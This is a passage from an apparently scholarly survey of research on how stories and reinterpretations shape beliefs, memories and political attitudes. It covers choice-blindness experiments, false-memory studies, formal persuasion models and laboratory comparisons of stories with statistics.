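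Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller argued in 1978 that the claim was almost impossible to disprove as stated. They also thought the test was unfair, because each shopper saw only one arrangement and couldn't have noticed a pattern that appears only when many shoppers are compared. Position may not have been the immediate cause, either. A shopper who works from left to right and prefers the latest pair unless it seems worse will often choose one on the right, and "I compared them and liked this one" is a fair description of what she did. In 1980 Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can report their thoughts accurately while solving a problem, but do worse when asked afterwards to explain why. This suggests that people are better at reporting their thoughts than at identifying what caused them.

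Choice blindness experiments avoid some of these objections, because the experimenter knows what the person chose. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked 120 people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces. On some trials they used a card trick to hand people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. Some justified the choice with features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. They may have sincerely liked the earrings, but the earrings can't have been why they chose the other face.

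### Changing people's political answers

Choosing between two strangers' faces hardly matters to anyone, so people might be more careful about politics. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues tested this in two experiments at Lund University in Sweden, with 140 and 232 participants, mostly in their twenties (*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, 2018).

Each participant used a tablet to mark their agreement with 12 statements about health care, education and the environment, such as a proposal for the state to take back control of elementary schools from municipalities. They answered on a scale from 0 to 100 and rated how confident they were. The experimenter then went over four of the answers with them. The software had secretly moved two of these to the opposite side of the scale, so someone who had marked 80 might now see 25.

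The researchers had randomly assigned people to two groups. One group read out each statement and said what their mark meant, for example that they disagreed to some extent. The other group did the same and then explained their reasons, while the experimenter avoided joining in. Anyone could press a button to change an answer. A few minutes later the participants filled in a paper questionnaire that repeated some of the statements, and about a week later they filled in another. The researchers revealed the trick only after the second questionnaire.

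Participants corrected 48% of the altered answers in the first experiment and 50% in the second. About three in ten corrected neither of their two altered answers. Participants were more likely to correct answers they had given confidently. People who did well on a short test of analytical thinking also corrected more, but those who described themselves as politically engaged did not.

The table combines both experiments. It shows how many points, on average, people had moved from their original answer towards the false one.

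| Response to the altered answer | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected it | 3–4 | about 2 |
| Accepted it and read it out | 20 | 10 |
| Accepted it and explained it | 30 | 20 |

In the first experiment, 73% of accepted answers were on the opposite side of the scale from the original a few minutes later, and 41% still were after a week. In the second, the figures were 67% and 47%. Some of this is ordinary fluctuation, since 12% and 17% of unaltered answers also changed sides after a week.

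The figures for accepted answers probably exaggerate the effect, because participants tended to accept changes to views they held less firmly. Comparing all the altered answers with all the untouched ones avoids this problem, since the software chose at random which answers to alter. This comparison gives a shift of about 12 or 13 points after a few minutes. After a week, the shift was about 5 points in one experiment and 7 in the other, which is still a good deal for a single false answer that nothing reinforced.

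The same problem affects the finding that explaining an answer made it last. People who had to explain their answers corrected about ten percentage points more of the altered ones, so they may have been left defending only their weakest views. Across all the altered answers, explaining added only about three points to the immediate shift, and this was not statistically significant in either experiment. People who talked for longer about an accepted answer did not shift their views further, either. It is plausible that people talk themselves into a position, but this study is only modest evidence for it.

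Strandberg and colleagues don't regard their participants as irrational. A person's past answer is normally good evidence of what she thinks, so it is reasonable to move towards it. People who accepted a false answer ended up roughly halfway between it and their true one. Some may also have wanted to stay consistent with what they had said in front of the experimenter. A week is too short to tell whether the change would have outlasted an argument with friends. Strandberg's *The malleability of political attitudes* describes related studies, conducted close to real elections, that also covered voting intentions.

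### Memories of things that never happened

Other researchers have tried to change people's memories of childhood, rather than of choices made minutes earlier. In the usual method, the researcher asks a relative for true events from a participant's childhood and adds an invented one, such as getting lost in a shopping mall. An interviewer goes through all the events with the participant, often more than once, and may ask the participant to imagine any they can't recall.

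In 2017 Alan Scoboria and colleagues collected 423 reports from eight such studies and classified them by the same rules. About 30% counted as false memories. In another 23%, the participant accepted to some degree that the event had happened but did not appear to remember it. The rate of false memories rose to 46% when the suggestion included details about the participant's life, the interviewer asked the participant to imagine the event, and there was no doctored photograph.

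These rates depend heavily on what counts as a memory. In a review published the same year, Chris Brewin and Bernice Andrews separated believing that an event happened, having some experience of recalling it, and being confident that the experience is a memory. They estimated that suggestion gives nearly half of participants some experience of recall, but that only about 15% have what most people would call a full memory. Other researchers disputed their reasoning. The definition also made a large difference to the results of a 2015 study, in which Julia Shaw and Stephen Porter reported that 70% of participants had developed false memories of committing a crime as teenagers. When Kimberley Wade and colleagues applied Scoboria's rules to the same reports, the figure fell to between 26% and 30%, and most of the other cases were reclassified as false beliefs.

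The 1995 shopping-mall study had only 24 participants, about a quarter of whom remembered the invented event at least in part. A 2023 replication with 123 participants reported a rate of 35%. Andrews and Brewin then re-examined the interviews and argued that some of the people counted as remembering had described real occasions when they got lost, or were very unsure of the invented details.

The distinction between belief and memory matters less for self-narration than it does in court, where a witness is supposed to report what she saw. If Maya's mother tells her that she burned her hand with a chemistry set at six, Maya can conclude that this is why laboratories make her nervous, even if she doesn't remember it. False beliefs of this kind can affect behaviour. In a 2008 experiment, Elke Geraerts and colleagues falsely suggested to participants that egg salad had made them ill as children.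 Four months later, those who had come to believe it ate fewer egg salad sandwiches than the others.

Invented stories can also affect memories of public events. The Association for Psychological Science's *Fake News Can Lead to False Memories* describes research from the week before Ireland's 2018 abortion referendum in which voters said they remembered fabricated news stories, especially ones that suited their side. But someone can misremember a politician's scandal without seeing themselves differently.

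### Giving students a different explanation

A new explanation of real events may be enough for an outsider to change how people narrate their own lives, without inventing anything. Sometimes even a story about somebody else has an effect. In *Empowering Stories*, Isberner, Richter and colleagues (2018) gave 77 people excerpts from Disney films or the corresponding books. Some excerpts featured heroines who stand up for themselves, such as Pocahontas, and others featured passive ones, such as Snow White. The heroines affected people's confidence in their ability to cope with difficulties, but only in those who were strongly absorbed in the story. The researchers measured this straight after the stories.

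Psychologists have aimed for longer-lasting effects by changing how students explain their own setbacks. Timothy Wilson, who later called this approach "story editing", tried it with Patricia Linville in 1982 on 40 first-year students who were worried about their grades. They told half of them that grades usually improve after the first year, and showed them videos of older students whose grades had improved. They hoped the students would then blame their poor grades on the difficulties of starting university instead of a lack of ability. Over the following year, one of the 20 students in this group dropped out, compared with five of the other 20. The numbers are very small, and two other psychologists later reanalysed the data and disputed the result.

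A 2011 study by Gregory Walton and Geoffrey Cohen attracted more attention. In a session of about an hour, 92 students at a selective American university read accounts in which older students had worried about fitting in and then stopped worrying. The students wrote about how their own experience matched these accounts and recorded a speech for future students, so that they would see themselves as giving advice instead of receiving help. Over the next three years, Black students who had taken part got better grades than those in a control group, which halved the gap in grades between Black and white students. Few participants could later recall what the session had been about.

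Larger trials have found smaller and less consistent benefits. In 2023 Walton and colleagues reported on a trial of an online version with 26,911 students at 22 colleges. The exercise increased the share who completed their first year full-time, mainly in groups that had tended to do worse, and only where the college gave those groups real opportunities to belong. Growth-mindset exercises, which teach students that ability can improve with effort, have a similar record. A national trial with about 12,000 American ninth-graders raised the grades of lower-achieving students by 0.1 points on a four-point scale. But when Brooke Macnamara and Alexander Burgoyne pooled 63 studies in 2023, they found an average effect of only d = 0.05, and no clear effect after correcting for publication bias. Another analysis that year was more favourable, at least for students whom researchers expected to benefit.

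If the exercise works by changing a student's story, it makes sense that its effect depends on the college. Suppose Maya comes to believe that first-year students usually struggle and then recover. She goes to see her tutor, the tutor helps, and her next mark is better, which gives her a reason to keep believing it. If the tutor never answers, the new story has nothing to support it and the old one will soon seem more realistic.

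### When someone else's version becomes one's own

People sometimes repeat another person's version of their lives out of politeness, or because an interviewer seems to expect it. That version has become their own only if they still give it later without prompting, take it for their own memory or reason, and act on it. Few experiments test all three conditions. The egg salad study comes closest, because it measured behaviour months later. Strandberg and colleagues measured questionnaire answers rather than behaviour.

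The best-supported finding is that people adopt someone else's version more readily when they had no firm view or clear memory to begin with. They are probably also more likely to adopt it if it seems to be their own, as in choice blindness, or comes from someone who ought to know, such as a parent. Adding their own details seems to matter for memories, since imagining an event is associated with higher rates of false recall, but the evidence that it matters for political opinions is weaker. Later events also matter, at least for students.

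Repeated conversations with one trusted person could bring all these conditions together. Dennett discusses patients, such as the woman known as Sybil, who seemed to develop many personalities in therapy. He thinks eager therapists and their patients probably invented most of these personalities together, innocently, although he believes a few patients had more than one self before therapy. The journalist Debbie Nathan later argued that Sybil's case was largely a product of her treatment. No experiment could ethically reproduce those years of sessions, so the laboratory results may underestimate the effect of a long relationship.

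Other people can also correct the story. Rea distinguishes the identity a person holds of herself from the identities that other people collectively hold for her. Maya's family may keep describing her as the one who gives up, whatever she thinks, and a friend who was there can tell her that it isn't true. She can check a claim about her school marks against her reports. But if someone tells her why she chose chemistry, she may have no record to check, and if Dennett is right, there may never have been a definite answer.

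## Formal models of how a story that fits the facts can mislead

Maya's two explanations for her failed exam both fit everything she remembers, so she can't tell from fit alone which is true. Psychologists and economists have built mathematical models of situations like hers. The models leave out imagery and feeling, and several treat a "narrative" as little more than a claim about what caused what. But researchers can use them to calculate how much a false account can change the beliefs of someone who already knows the facts.

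### Why added detail can feel convincing

According to the conjunction rule, two things can't both be more likely than either one alone. In symbols, Pr(A and B) = Pr(A) × Pr(B given A), and the last term is never more than 1. Suppose Nadia's story about why Tom left the party has five details: he heard the host's joke, took it to be about his divorce, felt humiliated, blamed the host and decided to go home. If each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that the whole story is true is

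0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people often judge an account to be more likely when it has more detail. They described Linda, an outspoken woman who had cared about discrimination as a student, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. They also asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983, and another group to estimate the chance that this would happen and the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The second group's average estimate was 0.47%, about three times the first group's 0.14%.

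Critics reply that people may take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she isn't a feminist. People also make fewer errors when asked how many of 100 women like Linda fit each description. The first objection is weaker against the forecasting result, because no forecaster saw both versions. The rule always holds, but it applies to the whole story, so Nadia could be wrong about one detail and still right that the joke upset Tom.

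Irrelevant detail can make people less confident. In *Fooling Yourself*, Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026) gave participants a story about thefts in a small town with two suspects. Each of ten rounds had a 45% chance of a clue against the real thief, a 30% chance of a clue against the other suspect and a 25% chance of an irrelevant clue about neither. Someone who starts undecided should be 60% sure after one clue against a suspect and 69% sure after two. An irrelevant clue should change nothing, but these clues pulled participants back towards 50%. The effect disappeared when the researchers replaced them with a message that there was no news.

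The invasion of Poland probably worked differently because it gave forecasters a cause for the break in relations. A cause makes the known facts easier to explain. If Tom felt humiliated and decided to go home, he would almost certainly leave early. A detailed story can therefore make the facts very likely even when the story itself is unlikely given those facts. A listener who judges the story only by how well it explains the facts will overrate it.

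### Reinterpreting facts the listener already knows

Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021), in *Using Models to Persuade*, model a listener who does this. The persuader can't hide or invent any facts, and can only suggest a new way to interpret them. An interpretation specifies how likely the facts would be if a hypothesis were true and how likely if it were false. The listener starts with a default interpretation, d, and adopts a new one, m, if it makes the known facts, h, at least as likely:

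Pr(h|m) ≥ Pr(h|d)

The vertical line means "given". Once she has adopted m, she works out her new belief in a hypothesis H by Bayes' rule, starting from her prior, Pr(H), which is how likely she thought H before considering the facts:

Pr(H|h, m) = Pr(H) × Pr(h|H, m) / Pr(h|m)

Pr(h|H, m) is a probability, so it can't be more than 1. Pr(h|m) can't be less than Pr(h|d), or she would have rejected m. Her new belief therefore has an upper limit:

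Pr(H|h, m) ≤ Pr(H) / Pr(h|d)

Suppose Maya initially thinks there is a 10% chance that she is in the wrong subject. By default she thinks that half of all students fail the first exam whether the subject suits them or not, so failing leaves her belief at 10%. An older student tells her that people in the wrong subject always fail the exam. He can raise her belief to at most 0.1 / 0.5 = 20%. If she had thought that only one student in five fails, he could raise it to at most 0.1 / 0.2 = 50%. The table gives the interpretation that reaches the limit in each case.

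| | Maya thought half of students fail | Maya thought one in five fail |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failing in the wrong subject | 100% | 100% |
| Chance of failing in the right subject | 44% | 11% |
| Overall chance of failing | 50% | 20% |
| Maya's new belief that she is in the wrong subject | 20% | 50% |

He can't do better by exaggerating. If he claimed that only people in the wrong subject fail, Maya's failure would have only a 10% chance under his explanation, and she would keep her own. Schwartzstein and Sunderam describe this as a trade-off between fit and movement, because an interpretation that makes the facts unsurprising also gives the listener little reason to change her mind. By this formula, telling new students that early failures are common might help partly because it raises Pr(h|d), which leaves less room for a discouraging interpretation.

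A false account can persuade even a listener who starts out believing the true one. In one example, an entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded, although the chance of success never changed. An investor who knows the chance was constant, but had no idea beforehand what it was, should expect the next company to succeed with probability 57%. A persuader claims that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count, which raises the estimate to 80%. This sequence of results has a probability of 8.3% under the false account but only 1.7% under the true one, so the investor adopts the false account. It fits better because the persuader chose the turning point after seeing the results.

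Schwartzstein and Sunderam think something similar happened with the business book *Good to Great*, which explained how 11 companies had come to outperform the stock market. When the book appeared in 2001, the companies' returns were eight times as likely under a model in which the companies had really changed as under one in which their average return had stayed the same. With nearly twenty more years of data, the returns were 25% less likely under the first model than under the second.

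More facts don't necessarily protect the listener. A politician's long record gives both supporters and opponents more to reinterpret, though some facts leave no room for this. If she is 29, she can't be president of the United States. Competition between persuaders doesn't reliably bring out the truth either, because each needs an account that fits the facts better than the other's, and this pushes both towards accounts that make the facts unsurprising. Schwartzstein and Sunderam apply this to a trial, where, according to an older psychological theory, jurors decide by building a story. In their model, when both lawyers are skilled, the juror reaches the same verdict she would have reached without any of the ambiguous evidence. A persuader also does better by sending each listener a private message than by sending everyone the same public one, and a chatbot can easily send private messages.

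The model's listener is naive. She never thinks of a new interpretation herself, doesn't consider how plausible an interpretation was to begin with, and overlooks that the persuader chose it after seeing the facts. A more careful investor might start with a 50% chance that the entrepreneur never changed, and divide the other 50% equally among the four points at which a change could have happened. The false account's advantage over the true one then shrinks from 5:1 to 1.25:1. Schwartzstein and Sunderam report that their main results still hold when listeners are somewhat sceptical of biased persuaders.

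In *Tailored Stories*, Aina models a persuader who offers several interpretations before seeing the facts, so that the listener can adopt whichever fits what happens. For example, a candidate could say before an election that a win would show the people's will and a loss would show fraud.

The upper limit also fails if the persuader can change the prior or add new facts. If the older student invents a cousin who failed the same exam and never recovered, he has given Maya false evidence, and the limit no longer holds. This matters for language models because they can invent a case as easily as they can reinterpret one.

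### Testing the model in the laboratory

*Narrative Persuasion* (Barron and Fries, 2024) tested these ideas by pairing investors with advisers online. Both saw whether an imaginary company had succeeded or failed in each of ten years. They knew that its chief executive had changed once and that its chance of success had changed at the same time. The adviser sent the investor an account consisting of the date of the change and the chance of success before and after it. The investor then estimated the current chance and earned more for being accurate. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was high, some if it was low and some if it was accurate, and the investor didn't know which kind of adviser had sent the account.

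In the version where advisers knew nothing that investors didn't, those who wanted a high estimate raised it by an average of 4.0 points compared with advisers who wanted accuracy, and those who wanted a low one reduced it by 5.6 points. Advisers exaggerated the current chance of success and also adjusted their claims about the previous chief executive to fit the record.

In one round, investors chose between an adviser's account and the true one, and picked the adviser's 49% of the time. A third of these advisers had no reason to mislead, so this doesn't mean that lies did as well as the truth. Barron and Fries also held a rival account's forecast fixed and changed only how well its supporting details fitted the record. When the details fitted well, investors were 7.8 percentage points less likely to choose the adviser's account.

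So fit matters, but less sharply than in the model. The model's listener switches as soon as another account fits better, whereas investors in the experiment became only gradually more likely to switch. Disclosing the advisers' incentives reduced the harm done by those who lied, but it didn't make estimates more accurate on average. Investors may also have become too suspicious of conflicted advisers who told the truth. Adding an account of the past to a forecast didn't make the forecast more persuasive on average, because good explanations made it more persuasive and bad ones made it less so. These accounts were sets of three numbers, with no characters or 
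plot, so the experiment is better evidence about interpretation than about storytelling.

### Hopeful stories about causes

*A Model of Competing Narratives* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2020) assumes that people prefer narratives that let them expect a more appealing future. It represents a narrative as a set of causal arrows leading from an action to an outcome. People estimate the strength of each arrow from real correlations, so a narrative can be based on accurate figures and still be wrong about what causes what.

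Imagine a city that is considering whether to give books to families. In homes with many books, 80% of children pass their exams, compared with 50% elsewhere. The books have no effect in this example. Educated parents simply buy more of them and also help with homework. At present, 40% of homes have many books, so 62% of children pass. The giveaway would raise that share of homes to 90%. According to the false narrative, giveaway → books → exam results, the proportion of children who pass would then be

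Pr(pass | giveaway) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77

In truth the pass rate would stay at 62%. Suppose the giveaway costs as much as a 10-point rise in the pass rate is worth. People who believe the false narrative expect a net result of 77 − 10 = 67. People who believe the truth would do nothing and expect 62. In Eliaz and Spiegler's model, the public favours the combination of narrative and policy with the highest expected result, so it chooses the false narrative and the giveaway, and the city gets 62 − 10 = 52.

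This narrative may not win forever, because people in the model learn from long-run correlations, which the policy changes. After the giveaway, many homes without educated parents also have books, so the pass rate in homes with many books falls to about 63%. The narrative then looks much less promising, and another may replace it. The model therefore allows several narratives to coexist, each with its own policy.

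*News Media as Suppliers of Narratives (and Information)* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2026) models news outlets that keep their audience engaged by making people feel as good as possible about what they expect to happen. In the model, false narratives work well together with biased information. When consumers differ, an outlet can polarise them with false narratives and no information at all. A company that rewards an AI system for keeping users engaged could have a similar incentive if hopeful stories keep users talking.

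That is a large assumption, since people also listen to stories that frighten them. Ana's neighbour put her off the measles vaccine with a story about side effects. The model can explain why people believe a frightening story that comes with a remedy, because the remedy gives them hope, but it has more trouble with a story that offers only fear. *Competing Narratives in Action*, by Angrisani, Samek and Serrano-Padial, provides some evidence for the role of hope. It uses a model in which people believe partly what they want to believe to explain which narratives about a health risk they adopted. It also finds that adopting false narratives increased infection rates.

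Correcting a false causal story may not leave the listener with a true one. *Causal Persuasion* (2026) shows that a persuader can sometimes discredit a listener's false story by revealing a variable it left out, and then replace it with another false story. In the book example, someone could point out the role of parents' education and then blame the poor results on something as irrelevant as the books.

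### Suspense without deception

In these models a false account gains support because it fits well or gives people hope. But a story can be gripping without misleading anyone. In *Suspense and Surprise* (2015), the economists Jeffrey Ely, Alexander Frankel and Emir Kamenica model an audience that enjoys changes in its beliefs. If μ is the audience's belief at each moment, surprise is the size of the latest change in μ. Suspense is high when μ may be about to change a lot, and one measure of it is the standard deviation of the next value of μ.

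Suppose a reader of a two-chapter mystery starts out 50% sure that the butler is guilty. If the first chapter reveals the culprit, her belief jumps to 0% or 100%. Suspense is 0.5 before that chapter and zero before the next. The writer can create more suspense in total by giving clues in the first chapter that move her belief to either 15% or 85%, then revealing the culprit in the second. Suspense is then about 0.35 before each chapter, or 0.71 in total. She learns the same truth in both versions. Her belief halfway through is also reasonable, because when she is 85% sure the butler is guilty, she will be right about 85% of the time.

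This works only because the reader understands how the writer gives out clues. Her current belief must equal the average of the beliefs she might hold next, so the writer can't push her in a chosen direction on average. A reader who took every clue at face value could spend most of the book believing something the clues didn't justify. The writer could also mislead readers by presenting invented events as real. Within these limits, the model shows that a story can hold attention without distorting the truth.

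Developers can now use suspense to steer AI writing directly. *Steering Readerly Dynamics* (Li, Kapadia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a small language model predicts how suspenseful the next passage should be, based on human-written stories. A larger model writes six versions of the passage, and a third model scores them and keeps the one closest to the target. The method brought the rise and fall of suspense or humour 12% to 35% closer to that in human-written stories. It was designed for entertainment, so it did not need to check facts. On a factual subject, selecting passages this way could favour either accurate or inaccurate versions.

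### Choosing the most compelling of 100 stories

Suppose an AI system writes 100 stories about measles, and a reward model keeps the most appealing one. A story's appeal is the sum of its accuracy, A, and its vividness, V. A and V are independent, and both follow bell curves with the same spread.

The winner will have much more appeal than the average story. Because A and V vary equally, each contributes half of that advantage on average. If the variance of V is three times as large, vividness contributes three quarters and accuracy only a quarter:

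accuracy's share = variance of A / (variance of A + variance of V) = 1 / (1 + 3) = 1/4

The most appealing of 100 stories is still more accurate than the average story, but less so than one chosen for accuracy alone. The best of 100 draws from a bell curve is about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so choosing for accuracy alone would give a story that much more accurate than average. Choosing for appeal gives a story 1.8 standard deviations more accurate than average when accuracy and vividness vary equally, and 1.25 when vividness has three times the variance.

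That changes if more vivid stories tend to be less accurate, for example because the most vivid measles stories describe very rare complications as if they were typical. In the table below, a negative correlation represents this case, and the variance of vividness stays at three times that of accuracy.

| Correlation between vividness and accuracy | Winner's accuracy, in standard deviations from the average |
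|---|---|
| 0 | +1.25 |
| −0.3 | +0.7 |
| −0.58 | 0 |
| −0.8 | −0.9 |

When the correlation between vividness and accuracy is more negative than about −0.58, the most compelling story is on average less accurate than one picked at random. Writing more candidates then lowers the winner's expected accuracy further. In the last case, the winner out of 1,000 would be about 1.1 standard deviations below average in accuracy. If vividness and accuracy varied equally, even a strong negative correlation would not push the winner's expected accuracy below average, because a more accurate story would gain enough appeal from its accuracy to make up for being less vivid.

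These results assume that readers can recognise accuracy and like it. If they can't, appeal depends on vividness alone, and the most appealing story is on average no more accurate than a random one, even when vividness and accuracy are independent. If the two conflict at all, it is less accurate than a random one. Real qualities also may not follow bell curves or add up so simply, and training a model changes the stories it writes as well as which ones a developer keeps. A developer could estimate the correlation by having experts check the accuracy of stories that readers have rated. Researchers have already found that models trained to persuade become less accurate, although a persuasive story may not be a compelling one.

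## Laboratory experiments that compare stories with arguments and statistics

For decades, psychologists and communication researchers have tested fuller stories than those in the formal models. Their results mean different things depending on whether the comparison group read another message or nothing.

In 1984, the communication scholar Walter Fisher proposed the narrative paradigm, one of the field's founding ideas. It holds that people are storytellers by nature and judge what they hear by whether it is coherent (narrative probability) and whether it fits what they know of life (narrative fidelity). Fisher contrasted this with the traditional view that people weigh arguments. But he thought that arguments are parts of larger stories, so his theory doesn't predict that stories will persuade better than arguments. To predict that, researchers need to identify a process that stories trigger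 and arguments don't.

### Why a story might persuade

The leading candidate explanation for how stories persuade is transportation, in which a reader's attention, mental imagery and feelings all centre on the story. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, suggested three ways this could change beliefs. An absorbed reader may raise fewer objections, may experience the events almost as if they had happened to her, and may grow fond of characters, whose views then carry more weight. The psychologist Richard Gerrig compared the reader to a traveller who loses touch with home and returns somewhat changed, but this comparison probably goes too far. Green and Appel's review *Narrative Transportation* (2024) describes evidence that attention rises and falls with suspense, and that the most absorbed viewers also think more about themselves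 and the real world.

Identification means taking on a character's perspective and goals. It often accompanies transportation, but a reader can be absorbed in a crime novel without identifying with any of its characters. Green and Appel describe an experiment with a story about two characters who disagree over demonstrations on an Israeli campus. Readers who identified with the character on the other side tended to become more moderate, while those who identified with the character on their own side became more extreme. A character who changes her mind may be especially persuasive. In a study of African Americans, a narrator who first doubted the COVID-19 vaccine and later came to favor it increased acceptance more than a narrator who was more positive from the start.

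Stories may also reduce counterarguing, which means raising objections to a message while taking it in. Someone who reads that a vaccine is safe can object that the manufacturer would say so, but someone reading Ana's story would spoil it by stopping to object. Ratcliff and Sun pooled experiments in 2020 and found that stories provoked less resistance than other messages, even when the intention to persuade was obvious. Krause and Rucker found in the same year that stories also make people think less about the arguments in a message. That helps a persuader whose arguments are weak, but one with strong arguments may do better to present the plain facts.

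Vividness is harder to define. Older definitions included emotional interest and mental imagery, which are effects on the reader, so researchers could hardly test whether vividness caused them. Braddock, Schumann and colleagues (2022), in *The Moderating Effects of “Dark” Personality Traits and Message Vividness*, instead define it as how specific a message is about people, their actions, the circumstances and the outcome. They cite an experiment that contrasted "an increase in the probability of an accident" with "a high risk of bloody, bone-crushing accidents". Neither phrase is a story, so part of a story's effect could come from vividness, which other kinds of message can also have. In the theft experiment by Albertazzi and colleagues, however, extra detail in the form of irrelevant clues made people less sure who the thief was.

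Finally, people may remember stories better. Mar and colleagues pooled the research in 2021 and found that people understand and recall stories more easily than explanatory texts. Most stories follow a familiar pattern, in which someone wants something, meets an obstacle and deals with it, and many are about relationships and feelings that readers already know. Michael Dahlstrom found that, within a story, people were more likely to accept claims that caused later events than claims that didn't affect the plot, and the difference lasted two weeks.

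### Absorbed readers and persuaded readers

Green and Brock developed the standard questionnaire for transportation. Readers rate statements such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it", and total scores range from 15 to 105. In their first three experiments, with 97, 69 and 274 students, everyone read "Murder at the Mall", a true story about a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death. The students then answered questions about violence, the freedom of psychiatric patients and whether the world is just.

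Green and Brock compared the more absorbed half of the readers with the less absorbed half. Across the three experiments combined, absorbed readers gave answers closer to the story on every measure, although many of the differences within individual experiments were not statistically significant. In the first experiment, absorbed readers scored 96 out of 120 on support for restricting psychiatric patients, and the others scored 87. In the second, readers also circled any passage that seemed false. Absorbed readers circled about 4 on average, and the others about 11.

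Everyone had read the same story, so these comparisons cannot show that absorption changed anyone's mind. Imagine 100 parents who worry about measles and rate the case for vaccination at 80 out of 100, and 100 unworried parents who rate it at 40. All of them read Ana's story, and it changes nobody's rating. But worried parents find the subject more gripping, so 80 of them become absorbed, compared with 20 of the unworried ones. The absorbed parents' average rating is

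(80 × 80 + 20 × 40) / 100 = 72

The other parents average 48. A researcher would find a 24-point gap between absorbed and unabsorbed readers even though the story had no effect.

Green and Brock recognised this problem. In a separate study of 50 people, they measured beliefs five to nine weeks before the reading and found that those beliefs did not predict absorption. That makes the explanation in the measles example less likely for their story, but other explanations remain. People who are easily moved, or who like to give researchers the answer they expect, could score high on both absorption and agreement.

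A better test randomly assigns readers to conditions meant to change how absorbed they are. Asking students to read as if they were actors preparing to play Katie's older sibling did not increase absorption. In the fourth experiment, Green and Brock reduced it instead. Students read about a starving boy and his dog who are stranded on an iceberg, refuse to harm each other, and are rescued by a pilot. Some students read normally, while others looked for words a fourth-grader might not understand. Everyone then rated their agreement with statements about loyalty and friendship.

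| Group | Absorption (15 to 105) | Agreement with the story's values (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Read normally | 63.8 | 4.86 |
| Looked for difficult words | 59.0 | 4.65 |
| Read an unrelated story or none | not measured | 4.50 |

The two groups of readers differed in agreement by about d = 0.34. This is better evidence that absorption matters, but the students who looked for difficult words, besides being less absorbed, remembered slightly less of the story. Once Green and Brock controlled for this, the difference in beliefs was no longer statistically significant. No one read an argument for loyalty, so the experiment could not show whether a good one would have worked just as well as the story.

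Later researchers have had similar trouble increasing absorption. Green and Appel conclude that reading instructions and distracting tasks can lower absorption but have not raised it above normal. Favourable reviews do raise it, and so did practice in imagining scenes through several senses. That practice also made readers more helpful afterwards. Reviews may be more useful for testing persuasion because they leave the story unchanged.

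### The same evidence arranged as a story

The psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie came closer to isolating the effect of story form. According to their story model, jurors arrange the evidence into an account of what happened rather than adding it up item by item. They fill the gaps with what they know about people and choose the verdict that best matches the account. Pennington and Hastie interviewed mock jurors who had watched a film of a murder trial and found that those who reached different verdicts had constructed different stories.

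That might only mean that people make up a story to fit a verdict they have already chosen. So in 1988 Pennington and Hastie varied how easy each side's story was to construct. Students heard evidence from a trial in which the defendant had stabbed a man after a quarrel and claimed self-defence. The experimenters kept the evidence the same in every version but presented each side's either in the order of the events or witness by witness, as a court would normally hear it.

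| Prosecution evidence | Defence evidence | Guilty verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Story order | Witness order | 78% |
| Witness order | Witness order | 63% |
| Story order | Story order | 59% |
| Witness order | Story order | 31% |

Changing only the order of the evidence moved the share of guilty verdicts by as much as 47 percentage points. But when both sides used the same kind of order, the share was nearly the same whether or not that order told a story. A side benefited when its story was easier to follow than the other side's. This resembles the formal models, in which an account wins by fitting the facts better than its rival.

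The experiment provides less evidence about the effects of imagery and feeling, because Pennington and Hastie added no scenes or characters. Putting events in order might help people mainly by saving them effort, and a clear diagram could do the same. The students also decided alone, whereas real jurors discuss the evidence and can rearrange it for each other.

### What remains after a day

People often act on information long after they receive it. For example, a parent might read about measles on Monday and see the doctor on Friday. Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2022), in *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, tested how much of a change in belief remains the next day.

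In the main experiment, 985 people estimated the chance that a randomly chosen review was positive for each of three imaginary products. At the start, any share of positive reviews was equally likely, so the sensible first estimate was 50%. For one product, people saw a statistic, for example that 4 of 13 randomly selected reviews were positive. For another, they learned whether a single review was positive or negative and read about the customer's experience. In one story, a rude waiter serves Justin stale-looking fish, and Justin decides never to return. For the third product, they received no information. They gave their estimates immediately and again the next day, and could win money for accuracy both times.

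| | Statistic | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Average change from 50%, at once | 20.6 points | 18.3 points |
| Average change from 50%, a day later | 5.6 points | 12.3 points |
| Share of the first effect that remained | 27% | 68% |
| Recalled the type of information and whether it was positive | 27% | 61% |

The published version, by Graeber and colleagues in 2024, reports the same result as a decline in the effect on beliefs over a day, of 73% for statistics and 32% for stories. People's first estimates were close to what Bayes' rule recommends, so they did not overrate the story at first. Their errors arose the next day, when many had forgotten the statistic, which usually covered more reviews than the story.

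Forgetting explains nearly all of the difference. Among people who correctly remembered what kind of information they had seen and whether it was positive or negative, there was almost no gap between stories and statistics. Graeber and colleagues attribute the forgetting to interference between similar memories. The fraction of positive reviews for one product is much like the fraction for another, whereas few other memories resemble the story of Justin's stale sushi. In further experiments, the gap grew as the number of products rose from one to three and then to six. Stories also lost more of their effect when they resembled each other. People remembered a statistic better when they were asked to imagine a typical review while looking at it.

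So a statistic can keep its influence if it is distinctive or if people can look it up when they need it. A leaflet on the fridge, for example, would remove much of the story's advantage. The experiment lasted only a day and concerned products nobody had an opinion about, whereas a parent who already distrusts vaccines has many other memories that could compete with Ana's story.

The same kind of durability may make false stories harder to correct. In *Learning From False Stories*, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) studied why false information can keep shaping beliefs after a correction. False numbers changed people's beliefs little or not at all, but false stories left a substantial effect. This effect disappeared when the researchers replaced the stories with more neutral versions, so it seems to come more from a story's favourable or unfavourable tone than from the story form itself.

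### False facts from fiction

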